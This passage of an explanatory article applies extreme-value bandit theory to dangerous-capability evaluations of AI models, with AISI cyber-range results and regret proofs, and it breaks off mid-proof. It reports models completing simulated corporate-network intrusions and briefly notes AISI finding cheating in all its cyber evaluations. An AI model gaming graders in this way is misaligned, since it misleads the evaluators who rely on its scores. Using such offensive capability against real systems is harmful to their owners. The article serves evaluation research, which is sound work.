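# Extreme-value bandits for finding the highest capability an AI system can reach

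## Why would an evaluator look for the best run instead of the average?

An extreme bandit, or max k-armed bandit, is the problem of dividing a limited number of trials among several sources of random results to get the highest possible single result. It is a variant of the multi-armed bandit, a standard model in statistics and computer science in which a player tries to win as much as possible in total. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Two researchers working on scheduling software proposed the variant in 2005. People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities have a similar problem. They have a limited number of attempts, can set up each one in many ways, and care mostly about the most dangerous thing any attempt achieves.

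### Evaluations, configurations and runs

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a pathogen. The evaluator gives the model a task that stands in for the harmful act and scores the outcome. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government's science department. Its simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag".

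Before a model can take such a test, someone has to write the prompt, choose which tools the model may use, and limit the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). They also have to build the scaffold, the software that carries out the model's actions, returns the results and prompts the model for the next step. These choices, together with the sampling settings that control how much randomness enters the output, make up a *configuration*. One scored attempt with one configuration is a *run*. Two runs of the same configuration can end very differently, since an early guess about where the weakness lies may determine hours of later work.

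A model's score can depend heavily on its configuration. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test of how well GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, could exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. The model exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities in the benchmark's original set-up. With a new scaffold from an effort called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could make several. The rise from 5% to 71% came from a better configuration and the rise to 100% came from more runs, so an evaluator has to budget for both.

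Even a token cap can hide an ability. AISI's narrow cyber tasks include six that would take a human expert at least eight hours. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers lifted the cap.

*Elicitation* means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to plan or to break up the task, giving it access to a command line or the internet, building scaffolds, having groups of model instances criticise each other's work, and generating many answers and keeping the best. The post cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold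 increase in training compute would. An evaluator who skips this work may declare a model harmless when a skilled user could make it dangerous within a week.

How hard an evaluator should search for the best run depends on which attackers they are worried about. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field they want to exploit, and the computing power they can buy. An amateur may stay with the first prompt that partly works, but a well-funded team will try hundreds of configurations and discard the bad ones. An average over all the configurations an evaluator tested therefore doesn't represent how a competent attacker would use the system.

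An attacker can choose the prompt, so an evaluator has good reason to look for the best configuration. The reason to look for the best run is weaker, because the best run also depends on luck, which an attacker can't control. The extreme bandit rewards both good set-up and good luck, and whether luck should be rewarded depends on how much one success is worth.

### From the highest total to the highest single score

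In the ordinary multi-armed bandit a player faces K slot machines, or arms, and has n pulls. Each arm pays out at random from its own distribution, which the player does not know. After every pull the player sees the payout and picks the next arm, trying to make the expected sum

E[X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ]

as large as possible, where Xₜ is the payout of pull t. The difficulty is a tension between exploration (pulling arms to learn about them) and exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far). For an evaluator, an arm is a configuration, a pull is a run, and n is the budget. If the player knew all the distributions there would be no difficulty at all: the right policy would be to pull the arm with the highest mean every time, whatever the budget.

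Cicirello and Smith (2005), in *The Max K-Armed Bandit*, kept the machines and changed the goal. Their player wants the largest possible value of

E[max(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)],

the expected best single payout.

They had a practical reason. A year earlier, in *Heuristic Selection for Stochastic Search Optimization*, Cicirello and Smith (2004) had worked on a form of project scheduling in which activities share limited resources and must fit within time windows. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in reasonable time. Planners therefore use heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing the next activity to place. A program that adds some randomness to a heuristic can build several different schedules, starting from scratch each time, and keep the best. If there are several heuristics, the program must also decide which one to use for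 the next restart.

The sum of rewards is the wrong measure here because a firm carries out only one schedule. The thousand worse ones use some processor time and are then discarded. In 2004 the pair used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to model how good the solutions from a strong heuristic would be. Their combination of heuristics was competitive with the best algorithm then known and improved on the best known solutions to some difficult benchmark problems. In 2005 they framed the same situation as a bandit problem and tested, in two scheduling domains, a policy that gives the heuristic that looks best a very rapidly growing share of the restarts.

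An example shows how much the change of goal matters. Suppose configuration A scores 50 out of 100 on every run, while configuration B scores 90 in 5% of its runs and 10 in the rest. B's mean is 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 10 = 14, so anyone who wants a high total should use only A. Fifty runs of A total 2,500 points, while fifty runs of B total about 700.

For the best single score, what counts is the chance that B produces at least one 90. All n runs of B miss with probability 0.95ⁿ, in which case the best score is 10. The expected best is therefore

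90 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) + 10 × 0.95ⁿ = 90 − 80 × 0.95ⁿ.

This passes 50 as soon as 0.95ⁿ falls below one half, which happens at n = 14.

| Runs | Expected best, all on A | Expected best, all on B | Expected best, one on A and the rest on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 50 | 28.1 | 57.4 |
| 13 | 50 | 48.9 | 68.4 |
| 14 | 50 | 51.0 | 69.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 83.8 | 86.8 |

So the better arm depends on the budget, which never happens in the ordinary problem. If the evaluator has to use every run on a single configuration, A is the right choice with thirteen runs and B with fourteen. The last column also shows that a second run of A adds nothing, because it can only repeat the 50 the evaluator already has, while each run of B still has one chance in twenty of adding 40 points. A run's value depends only on how far it might beat the current record, so an evaluator who knew both distributions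 would run A only once.

A real evaluator does not know the score distributions. About 60% of the time, ten runs of B contain no 90, and the evaluator cannot distinguish B from a configuration that always scores 10. Even if one of the ten runs scores 90, B's mean is only 18, and a method built to maximise the total score would still prefer A.

### When one success is enough

In the scheduling problem, the best single result is the obvious target because failures have almost no consequences and the program can immediately identify the best schedule. Dangerous uses of AI vary widely in how much they share these features.

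For software exploits, the best run is almost all that matters. An attacker can install a copy of the target program, run the model against it a thousand times in private, see which attempt broke in, and then use the working code on any number of victims. One success can also be enough when the harm can't be undone, as when someone steals a confidential database. In such cases a configuration that succeeds in 1% of runs is almost as alarming as one that succeeds in half of them, and reporting only the mean score would hide how dangerous it is. The case is less clear for a pathogen recipe. The text is easy to copy, but a reader without a laboratory may be unable to tell the one correct recipe from ninety-nine plausible failures.

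Whatever the attacker's situation, the best run also gives an evaluator the most informative evidence of what the system can do. Barnett and Thiergart describe demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound, since the system can do at least this much, though they warn that success on a test task may not carry over to a real one. It is much harder to tell what an unsuccessful search shows. The best run is the most informative because it sets the highest lower bound.

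The argument against looking for the best run is that some uses need reliability. A criminal who wants a model to run a fraud from start to finish, day after day, needs it to work most of the time, and so does anyone who has only one chance at a target. AISI uses a reliability standard when it tracks trends. Its cyber time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. One lucky success on a ten-hour task would hardly have changed that figure.

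Many attackers could afford to repeat an attack until it succeeds, which weakens cost as an objection to looking for the best run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the price of a 100-million-token attack run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If failures carried no other penalty, an attacker with a 5% success rate would need twenty runs per success on average, or about $1,700.

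Detection is the serious objection. Suppose that each attempt on a live target succeeds with probability p, and that each failed attempt alerts the defenders with probability d, after which they shut the attacker out for good. The chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

If failures are silent (d = 0), this probability equals 1 for any p above zero, and the best run is all an evaluator needs to know. If d = 0.5, an attacker with a 5% success rate per attempt gets through less than 10% of the time, while one with a 60% success rate gets through 75% of the time. These attackers pose very different threats even though their best runs are the same. Practising on a private copy of the target lowers d, so the extreme bandit suits exploits that can be developed on a copy better than it suits live intrusions.

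Looking for the best run also makes an evaluation more vulnerable to scoring errors, because one falsely high score can become the reported result. Suppose a flaw in the grader gives configuration A a false 100 in one run out of a hundred. A's mean rises only from 50 to 50.5, but over fifty runs the evaluator has a 39% chance of reporting a false 100 as the best result. This is a practical concern because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anyone who searches for the best run has to read its transcript before trusting the score.

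### What ten runs at one cyber range show

AISI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for the model to attack, provide figures that illustrate these distinctions. The best documented is "The Last Ones", an attack on a corporate network with four subnets and about twenty machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a chain of 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, covering reconnaissance, credential theft, movement from machine to machine and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

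In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, ten times with up to 100 million tokens a run. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed the attack in 3 of the 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI reported that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10.

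In April, the average rose from 16 steps for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, mostly because three of Mythos Preview's ten runs completed the attack. Those three runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. The seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, only a couple more than Opus 4.6's average. If all ten runs had stalled at step 22, the average would have been the same, but no model would yet have completed the attack.

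The best run showed the change immediately by completing all 32 steps, but the best score could not rise any further on this range. It is 32 for the April checkpoint, the May checkpoint and GPT-5.5, even though the May checkpoint finished twice as often as the other two. An evaluator needs the success rate to see that difference, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The May checkpoint was probably more reliable than the April one, but these runs alone leave room for doubt. Better evidence comes from AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which the April checkpoint never completed and the May checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

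This suggests looking for the best run until some configuration has finished the task, since any budget spent on estimating averages before then is largely wasted. Once a run has succeeded and its transcript confirms the success, there is no higher score to find on that task. The remaining runs are then more useful for measuring how often the model succeeds, or for trying a harder task.

The Last Ones also does not penalize failure. It has no active defenders, and setting off alarms has no consequences for the model, so AISI declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. In the formula above, the range measures p with d fixed at zero.

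AISI then built harder ranges. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The same model failed every time on Zero Energy, a better-protected network in which the designers had planted no route to compromise. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two newer OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth run lost to an infrastructure fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

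Both models have reached the maximum best score and success rate, so only time and cost still separate them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The best run is informative again when measured by time and cost instead of score. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Someone buying attacks in bulk would pay closer to the typical price, but a defender deciding how quickly the security team must react should plan around the five hours.

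Two perfect success rates don't show whether defenders would have detected the models. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a router misconfigured by accident let the models reach internal systems from the start. The network ran automated protection software, but Help Net Security notes that it had no security operations centre and no human or AI responders. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

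## How does the best result grow with the number of runs?

In the example with configurations A and B, all n runs of B missed the score of 90 with probability 0.95ⁿ. The same reasoning gives the full distribution of the best result for any kind of score. Let F(x) be the chance that a single run scores x or less. The best of n runs is at most x exactly when every run is at most x, and if the runs are independent their probabilities multiply:

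P(best ≤ x) = F(x) × F(x) × … × F(x) = F(x)ⁿ.

The chance that at least one run beats x is therefore 1 − F(x)ⁿ. If a configuration beats some score in 1% of its runs, the chance that at least one run beats that score is 10% in ten runs, 63% in a hundred and 99% in five hundred.

A quick way to estimate the best result of n runs is to find the score that one run in n exceeds. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, call this the typical value of the maximum. With a hundred runs, it is the cutoff for the top 1% of scores, and with ten thousand runs, the top 0.01%. As the number of runs grows, the best result depends more on the far upper tail of the distribution and less on the average run.

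The theory assumes independent results, but it still works reasonably well when they are slightly dependent. Pruszczyk and Schehr consider a sequence in which each result resembles its neighbours and the resemblance fades over, for example, ten runs. If we divide the sequence into blocks of ten and keep the best result from each, those results are nearly independent, so the same theory applies to a tenth as many items. That argument doesn't cover a fault that affects every run alike, such as a broken tool that makes the task impossible.

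### The three limiting shapes

For a fixed x, F(x)ⁿ shrinks to zero as n grows, unless no run can exceed x. To see the shape of the distribution for large n, one has to rescale the best score by subtracting a suitable number aₙ and dividing by another, bₙ. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if some choice of aₙ and bₙ makes the distribution of (best − aₙ)/bₙ converge to a limit that isn't concentrated on a single point, then that limit has one of three forms, up to a further shift and stretch.

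| Limit | Chance that the rescaled best is at most y | Scores that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | exp(−e^(−y)), for every y | Light tails, such as normal and exponential scores |
| Fréchet | exp(−y^(−α)) for y > 0, and 0 otherwise | Heavy tails with tail index α |
| Weibull | exp(−\|y\|^κ) for y < 0, and 1 otherwise | Many scores with a ceiling; κ > 0 describes how scores thin out just below it |

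The theorem describes maxima in the way the central limit theorem describes averages. Averages of almost any well-behaved score approach a normal distribution, whereas maxima can approach one of three types of distribution, depending on the tail of the score distribution.

All three formulas follow from the fact that (1 − t/n)ⁿ approaches e^(−t) as n grows. For an exponential score, the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x). At x = ln n + y that chance is e^(−y)/n, so F(x)ⁿ = (1 − e^(−y)/n)ⁿ, which approaches the Gumbel formula. For a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding x is about Cx^(−α), setting x = (Cn)^(1/α) × y makes that chance about y^(−α)/n, and the limit is Fréchet. For a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting x = 1 + y/n with y negative makes the chance |y|/n, and the limit is Weibull with κ = 1.

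The Fréchet formula needs some care, because Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, a central paper on the problem, print it without the minus sign on the exponent. Their version would make the chance of staying below x fall as x rises, which is impossible. With a starting point m and a scale s, the correct formula is

P(x) = exp(−((x − m)/s)^(−α)), for x > m.

Vivo (2015), in *Large deviations of the maximum of independent and identically distributed random variables*, points out that a score with a ceiling has a Gumbel limit rather than a Weibull one if its density falls to zero near the ceiling faster than any power of the distance to the ceiling. The theorem also applies only to scores that have such a limit, and some do not. For example, the best value of a pass/fail score jumps to 1 at the first pass and stays there.

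### Growth in numbers

For a uniform score, one spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected best is the area above the curve xⁿ:

E[best] = ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1).

The gap to the ceiling is 1/(n + 1), so doubling the number of runs roughly halves it. The table compares this with four score distributions that have no ceiling. The Pareto columns show heavy-tailed distributions with C = 1, where the chance of exceeding x is exactly x^(−α) for x above 1.

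| Runs | Uniform, 0 to 1 | Normal, mean 0, deviation 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, α = 4 | Pareto, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 3.9 | 17.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 3.85 | 9.79 | 12.3 | 177 |

Vivo's formula for the exponential column amounts to the exact sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, so the hundredth run adds a hundredth of a point to the expected best. The sum is close to ln n + 0.577, so multiplying the number of runs by 100 adds about 4.6 points, however many runs there were already.

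If scores are normally distributed, the expected best of n runs grows more slowly still. It equals the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple depends only on n (Gwern, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*). The multiple has no simple exact formula, but it can be computed by numerical integration. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, tabulates the expected distance between the highest and lowest of n standard normal scores, which by symmetry is twice the multiple. For 100 runs the distance is 5.015, so the multiple is 2.51. Going from 100 runs to 10,000 raises the multiple by only 1.34. At the roughly $85 that AISI quotes for a long attack run, an evaluator would pay $850,000 instead of $8,500 to raise the expected best by 13 points on a score with a standard deviation of 10.

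Textbooks often give the multiple as √(2 ln n), which is right for enormous n and badly off for the budgets evaluators have. At a hundred runs it yields 3.03. *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018), a paper on random walks, states a better approximation,

√(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π − 2γ)/√(8 ln n), with γ ≈ 0.577,

which yields 2.56. SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* advises against such large-n formulas for small and moderate samples, and warns that they are still not very close at n = 1,000. A lookup table is safer.

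Heavy tails behave quite differently. Carpentier and Valko prove that for α above 1 the expected best is approximately

(Cn)^(1/α) × Γ(1 − 1/α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The factor (Cn)^(1/α) is the typical value, and the gamma factor is the mean of the Fréchet limit. With α = 2, a hundredfold budget multiplies the expected best by ten, from about 18 to 177. With α = 4 it multiplies it by a little over three, from about 3.9 to 12. *Extremes and Records* (2019) summarises the contrast between the classes: more runs stretch a Fréchet maximum by n^(1/α), shift a Gumbel maximum by ln n, and shrink a Weibull maximum's gap to the ceiling by n^(1/κ).

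The expected best result can also be a poor guide to what one search will find. For normal scores, the best result varies less from search to search as n grows, and for exponential scores its standard deviation levels off at about 1.28. For heavy tails, the spread grows as fast as the best result. With α = 2 and a hundred runs, half of all searches end with a best score between about 8.5 and 18.6. About 73% end below the expected value of 17.7, because a few enormous scores pull the average up. With α = 1.1, about 93% of searches end below the corresponding expected value.

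When α is 1 or less, the expected best score is infinite, even for a single run. The mean of a positive score is the area under the curve that gives the chance of exceeding each x, and for a heavy tail that curve is Cx^(−α). If α = 1, each doubling of x adds the same area, C × ln 2, so the total grows without limit. If α is smaller, each doubling adds more than the one before. The best of n runs is at least as large as the first run, so its expectation is infinite too.

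Any plan that gives such a configuration even one run has an infinite expected maximum, so we can't use it to tell a good plan from a bad one. Each search still returns finite scores. For the Cauchy distribution, a standard example with α = 1, Pruszczyk and Schehr find that the typical maximum after n runs is about n/π, or about 32 for a hundred runs.

### The better configuration changes with the budget

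Suppose one configuration, Steady, has normally distributed scores with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and another, Erratic, has mean 40 and standard deviation 15. If the expected best of n runs is mₙ standard deviations above the mean, the expected best scores are 50 + 10mₙ for Steady and 40 + 15mₙ for Erratic, which are equal when mₙ = 2. A table of expected normal maxima from the University of Washington gives mₙ as 1.998 for 27 runs and 2.014 for 28. Steady therefore has the higher expected best score up to 27 runs, and Erratic has the higher one from 28 on. At ten runs, the expected best scores are 65.4 for Steady and 63.1 for Erratic, and at a hundred they are 75.1 and 77.6.

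The crossing point is very sensitive to the means. If Erratic's mean were 35 instead of 40, mₙ would have to reach 3, which would move the crossing point from 28 runs to about 440. A five-point error is easy to make when estimating a mean from a handful of runs.

An evaluator who can mix Steady and Erratic should again judge each run by how much it would raise the current record on average. When the record is 50, another run of Steady adds an average of 4.0 points, compared with 2.3 for Erratic. The average gains are equal at a record of about 65, and at 75 Erratic's is two and a half times Steady's. If the evaluator knows both distributions, it makes sense to start with Steady and switch to Erratic once the record passes about 65.

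With enough runs, a heavier-tailed score distribution always gives the higher best result, but that may take more runs than the evaluator can do. In the growth table, the exponential score is ahead of the Pareto score with α = 4 at both 10 and 100 runs, and the Pareto score overtakes it only at around 2,000. An evaluator with 200 runs who picks the configuration with the heaviest tail may therefore be picking one that would lead only after ten times as many runs. Selecting for high averages can lead to the opposite mistake. Carpentier and Valko observe that heavy-tailed sources often have small means, so a method that selects this way would pass them over, as it would configuration B. Methods built for heavy tails must also deal with the problem of whether a short series of runs can reveal α at all.

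### What happens when the score changes scale

Many scores can reasonably be written on more than one scale. For example, a proportion x between 0 and 1 can also be written as odds, x/(1 − x), or log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Both rise whenever x rises, so the runs stay in the same order and the same run is best on all three scales.

The tail class depends on the scale used for the score. On the raw scale, the uniform score has a ceiling and a Weibull limit. In log-odds, its chance of exceeding t is 1/(1 + e^t), which is close to e^(−t) for large t, so the limit is Gumbel. In plain odds, its chance of exceeding y is 1/(1 + y), a heavy tail with α = 1. The same hundred runs therefore have an expected best of 0.990 on the raw scale, 5.18 in log-odds and infinity in odds.

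Taking logarithms similarly removes a heavy tail. The logarithm of a Pareto score is an exponential score with mean 1/α, so the class changes from Fréchet to Gumbel. Some rescalings leave the class unchanged. Exponentiating a normal score produces a lognormal one, which has a much longer tail but is still in the Gumbel class, according to a table in *Extreme fluctuations in noisy task-completion landscapes on scale-free networks*. Whether a model's results are heavy-tailed therefore depends on the scale, and a method that assumes heavy tails may suit a raw count but not its logarithm.

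Rescaling also changes the expected maximum as a target, because converting an average to a curved scale generally gives a different result from averaging the converted scores. Converting the raw expectation of 0.990 into log-odds gives 4.61, while averaging the log-odds themselves gives 5.18. For a scale that curves upwards throughout, Jensen's inequality says that averaging after the conversion never gives less than averaging before it. *Notes on constants for maxima of Rademacher averages* (2026) applies this by converting uniform scores into the sizes of normal ones, which turns n/(n + 1) into a lower bound on the expected largest size.

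The scale used to score runs can change which configuration has the higher expected best result. Suppose the score is the number of machines a model takes over. One configuration scores 30 in every run, while a second scores 100 in 5% of runs and 1 in the rest. In ten runs the second has a 40% chance of reaching 100, so its expected best is about 41 machines, against 30 for the first. If the evaluator instead scores runs by the base-10 logarithm of the count, the second configuration's expected best is 0.80 and the first's is 1.48. Individual runs keep the same order on both scales, but the step from 30 machines to 100 is larger than the step from 1 to 30 on the raw scale and smaller on the logarithmic one. Someone has to judge which scale better reflects the harm in question, and can't do so from the statistics alone.

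The median of the best result avoids this problem because it converts along with the scale. Judged by medians, Erratic overtakes Steady at 31 runs instead of 28, on any increasing scale. Changing the scale also doesn't affect the chance of passing a fixed danger level, 1 − F(x)ⁿ. This measure suits an evaluator whose rules already name such a level, but someone still has to judge where the level should be. If it is 20 machines, the configuration that always takes over 30 machines is certain to reach it and the other has a 40% chance. If it is 50, the reliable configuration never reaches it.

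## What can a search for the best result guarantee?

An evaluator who doesn't know the score distributions will spend some runs on poor configurations. No method can promise a high score, because it may be that no configuration ever produces one. A method can at most promise to do nearly as well as an oracle, an imagined searcher who knows every distribution from the start. The *extreme regret* of a method with a budget of n runs is the shortfall

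E[oracle's best score in n runs] − E[method's best score in n runs].

Guarantees usually describe what happens to this shortfall as n grows. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) distinguishes a weak standard, under which the method's expected best divided by the oracle's tends to 1, from a strong standard, under which the difference tends to 0. With heavy tails, a method can meet the weak standard but fail the strong one. Suppose the oracle uses all n runs on a configuration with tail index α = 2, while the method wastes n^0.6 of its runs elsewhere. The wasted share tends to 0, so the ratio tends to 1. But the expected best grows like √n, so the difference grows like n^0.1. The difference would vanish only if the number of wasted runs grew more slowly than √n.

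### When a small regret means little

Nishihara, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2016), in *No Regret Bound for Extreme Bandits*, argue that extreme regret is a poor measure when scores have a ceiling. Any method that keeps trying every configuration will eventually get arbitrarily close to the highest ceiling, as will the oracle, so the regret vanishes however badly the method divides its runs. If all the configurations share a ceiling, the regret vanishes even for a method that only ever runs one of them. Their paper is about tuning machine-learning models, where the aim is the lowest error, but the results also apply to finding the highest score, with the sign of the scores reversed.

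Suppose nine of ten configurations always score 0. The oracle gives all its runs to the other one, while an equal split gives that configuration only 10% of the runs. The table shows the expected best score from 1,000 runs under each strategy if the good configuration's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, exponential with mean 1, or Pareto with α = 2.

| Good configuration | Oracle's expected best | Equal split's expected best | Regret | Regret as the budget grows | Runs the equal split needs to match the oracle |
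|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.9990 | 0.9901 | 0.0089 | Shrinks to 0 | About 10,000 |
| Exponential | 7.49 | 5.19 | 2.30 | Stays near 2.30 | About 10,000 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 56.1 | 17.7 | 38.3 | Grows like √n | About 10,000 |

In the uniform case, the equal split wastes nine runs in ten and still has almost no regret. It can also meet the weak standard when scores have no ceiling. In the exponential case, its regret stays at about 2.3 points while the oracle's expected best keeps rising, so the ratio of its expected best to the oracle's tends to 1. The equal split fails both standards only in the Pareto case, where its expected best stays at about 32% of the oracle's.

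The last column is the same in every row, and it is the basis of the measure that Nishihara and colleagues propose instead. Let n′ be the smallest number of runs with which the method's expected best equals or exceeds what the oracle expects from n runs. The *run-ratio form* of extreme regret is

n′ / n.

A value of 10 means the method needs ten times the oracle's budget. A method has "no extreme regret" if, for every set of distributions, the ratio eventually stays below any number greater than 1.

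Comparing shortfalls from the ceiling would not have solved the problem. Suppose one configuration passes a test in 99% of its runs and another never passes. A method that wastes its first run and makes no other mistakes is always a hundred times as likely as the oracle to have no pass yet. If the good configuration's scores are uniformly distributed instead, the same mistake makes almost no difference to the shortfall. The run-ratio form is a fair measure of one wasted run because it gives (n + 1)/n in both cases.

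Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the run-ratio form. But because it compares expected values, switching to a curved scale such as log-odds can change it, and it is useless for tails so heavy that the expected best score is infinite. In the ordinary bandit, where the goal is a high total score, the ratio of runs is close to 1 plus the regret divided by the oracle's total. The regret of standard methods for that problem grows only like ln n, so their ratio tends to 1.

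### Which oracle should a method be compared with?

When only the best score counts, there are several sensible things an oracle might do, and Nishihara and colleagues describe three of them.

The *single-configuration oracle* is given the budget and uses all of it on the configuration with the highest expected best score. The *optimal oracle* is also given the budget, but it can mix configurations and change its plan as scores come in. The *greedy oracle* isn't given the budget. Before each run, it picks the configuration that will raise the current record the most on average, as in the Steady and Erratic example.

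Two runs are enough to separate them. Let A always score 1/2, and let B score 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. The expected best is

- A twice: 0.5
- B twice: 1 − (3/4)² = 0.4375
- one run of each: 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.625.

The single-configuration oracle therefore runs A twice, for an expected best result of 0.5, although a fixed plan with one run each of A and B does better. The greedy oracle starts with A, because 0.5 is more than 0.25, and then switches to B, because another run of A can't improve the best result. Its expected best result is 0.625, the same as the optimal oracle's.

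Being greedy can also be a mistake. Suppose A always scores 0.52 and another configuration, U, has scores distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The greedy oracle again starts with A, since U's mean is only 0.5, and then runs U, for an expected best score of 0.635. Two runs of U would give 0.667. The optimal oracle gets 0.669 by starting with U and switching to A only if the first score is below 0.2. The greedy oracle makes the wrong first choice because it compares only means, while a spread of scores helps more when another run will follow.

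Changing plan helps more when the safe choice can fail. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) use nearly the same pair of choices in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, except that the safe one sometimes scores 0. If it fails 10% of the time, a fixed plan of one safe run and one risky run has an expected best score of 0.588. Starting with the safe choice and repeating it only if it fails raises this to 0.608. They also prove that an optimal plan needs very little memory. When each run is a single choice, the plan can depend only on the best score so far and the number of runs left.

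In *Materials Discovery using Max K-Armed Bandit*, Kikkawa and Ohno (2022) point out that the greedy oracle is also complicated to use as a standard of comparison because it chooses according to its own record, which may differ from the searcher's. For example, an oracle whose record is 70 would run Erratic next, but a searcher whose record is 58 would gain more on average from another run of Steady. They therefore define an oracle that chooses according to the searcher's record.

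All three oracles make the same choices if one configuration is at least as likely as every other to exceed any given score. Otherwise, the optimal oracle is the most demanding standard. Nishihara and colleagues prove their main result against the single-configuration oracle. The result also holds against the optimal oracle, because the optimal oracle never does worse than the single-configuration one.

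### Why no method beats an equal split in the worst case

The main result, an impossibility theorem, is that for any search method there are K score distributions for which the run ratio repeatedly reaches about K or more, however large the budget becomes. With twenty configurations, the method would repeatedly need about twenty times as many runs as the oracle, or more, on these distributions.

The central idea needs only one rare score. Suppose one configuration scores 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, and all the others always score 0. Until its first success, a method sees nothing but zeros, so it might as well have written its schedule in advance. Let the schedule give m₁, m₂, …, m_K runs to the K configurations, n′ in total. If the good configuration is equally likely to be any of them, the chance of missing the rare score is

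[(1 − q)^m₁ + (1 − q)^m₂ + … + (1 − q)^m_K] / K ≥ (1 − q)^(n′/K).

The inequality holds because (1 − q)^m curves upwards as a function of m, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average m. The two sides are equal when every configuration gets the same number of runs. The right-hand side is also the oracle's chance of missing with n′/K runs, so no schedule with n′ runs can do better than that on average over the hiding places.

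Suppose only one of ten configurations can produce the rare score, and it does so in q = 1% of its runs. With 100 runs, the oracle has a 63% chance of finding the score and an equal split has a 10% chance. A method that picks five configurations and runs each 20 times has an 18% chance if the good one is among them and no chance otherwise, which averages 9% if each configuration is equally likely to be the good one. The equal split needs 1,000 runs to match the oracle's 63%. Any other schedule needs 1,000 or more for at least one choice of the good configuration.

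Nishihara and colleagues extend this idea to an endless series of rare scores, so that finding one doesn't help a method find the next. Their proof has five steps.

1. They choose probabilities q₁, q₂, q₃, … that fall extremely fast, with qᵢ = (8K)^(−(i!)²). At level i, they place the score 1 − qᵢ in one of the K configurations, which then produces it with probability qᵢ. All the remaining probability goes to a score of 0. Each level is much closer to 1 than the last, and much rarer.
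2. They give the oracle nᵢ = ln(1/qᵢ)/qᵢ runs, rounded up. If it spends them on the configuration that holds level i, it misses that level with probability (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ, which is at most qᵢ. Its expected best is therefore within 2qᵢ of 1.
3. Scores from earlier levels tell the method nothing about where level i is. By the averaging argument, its chance of still missing level i after n′ runs is therefore at least about e^(−qᵢn′/K).
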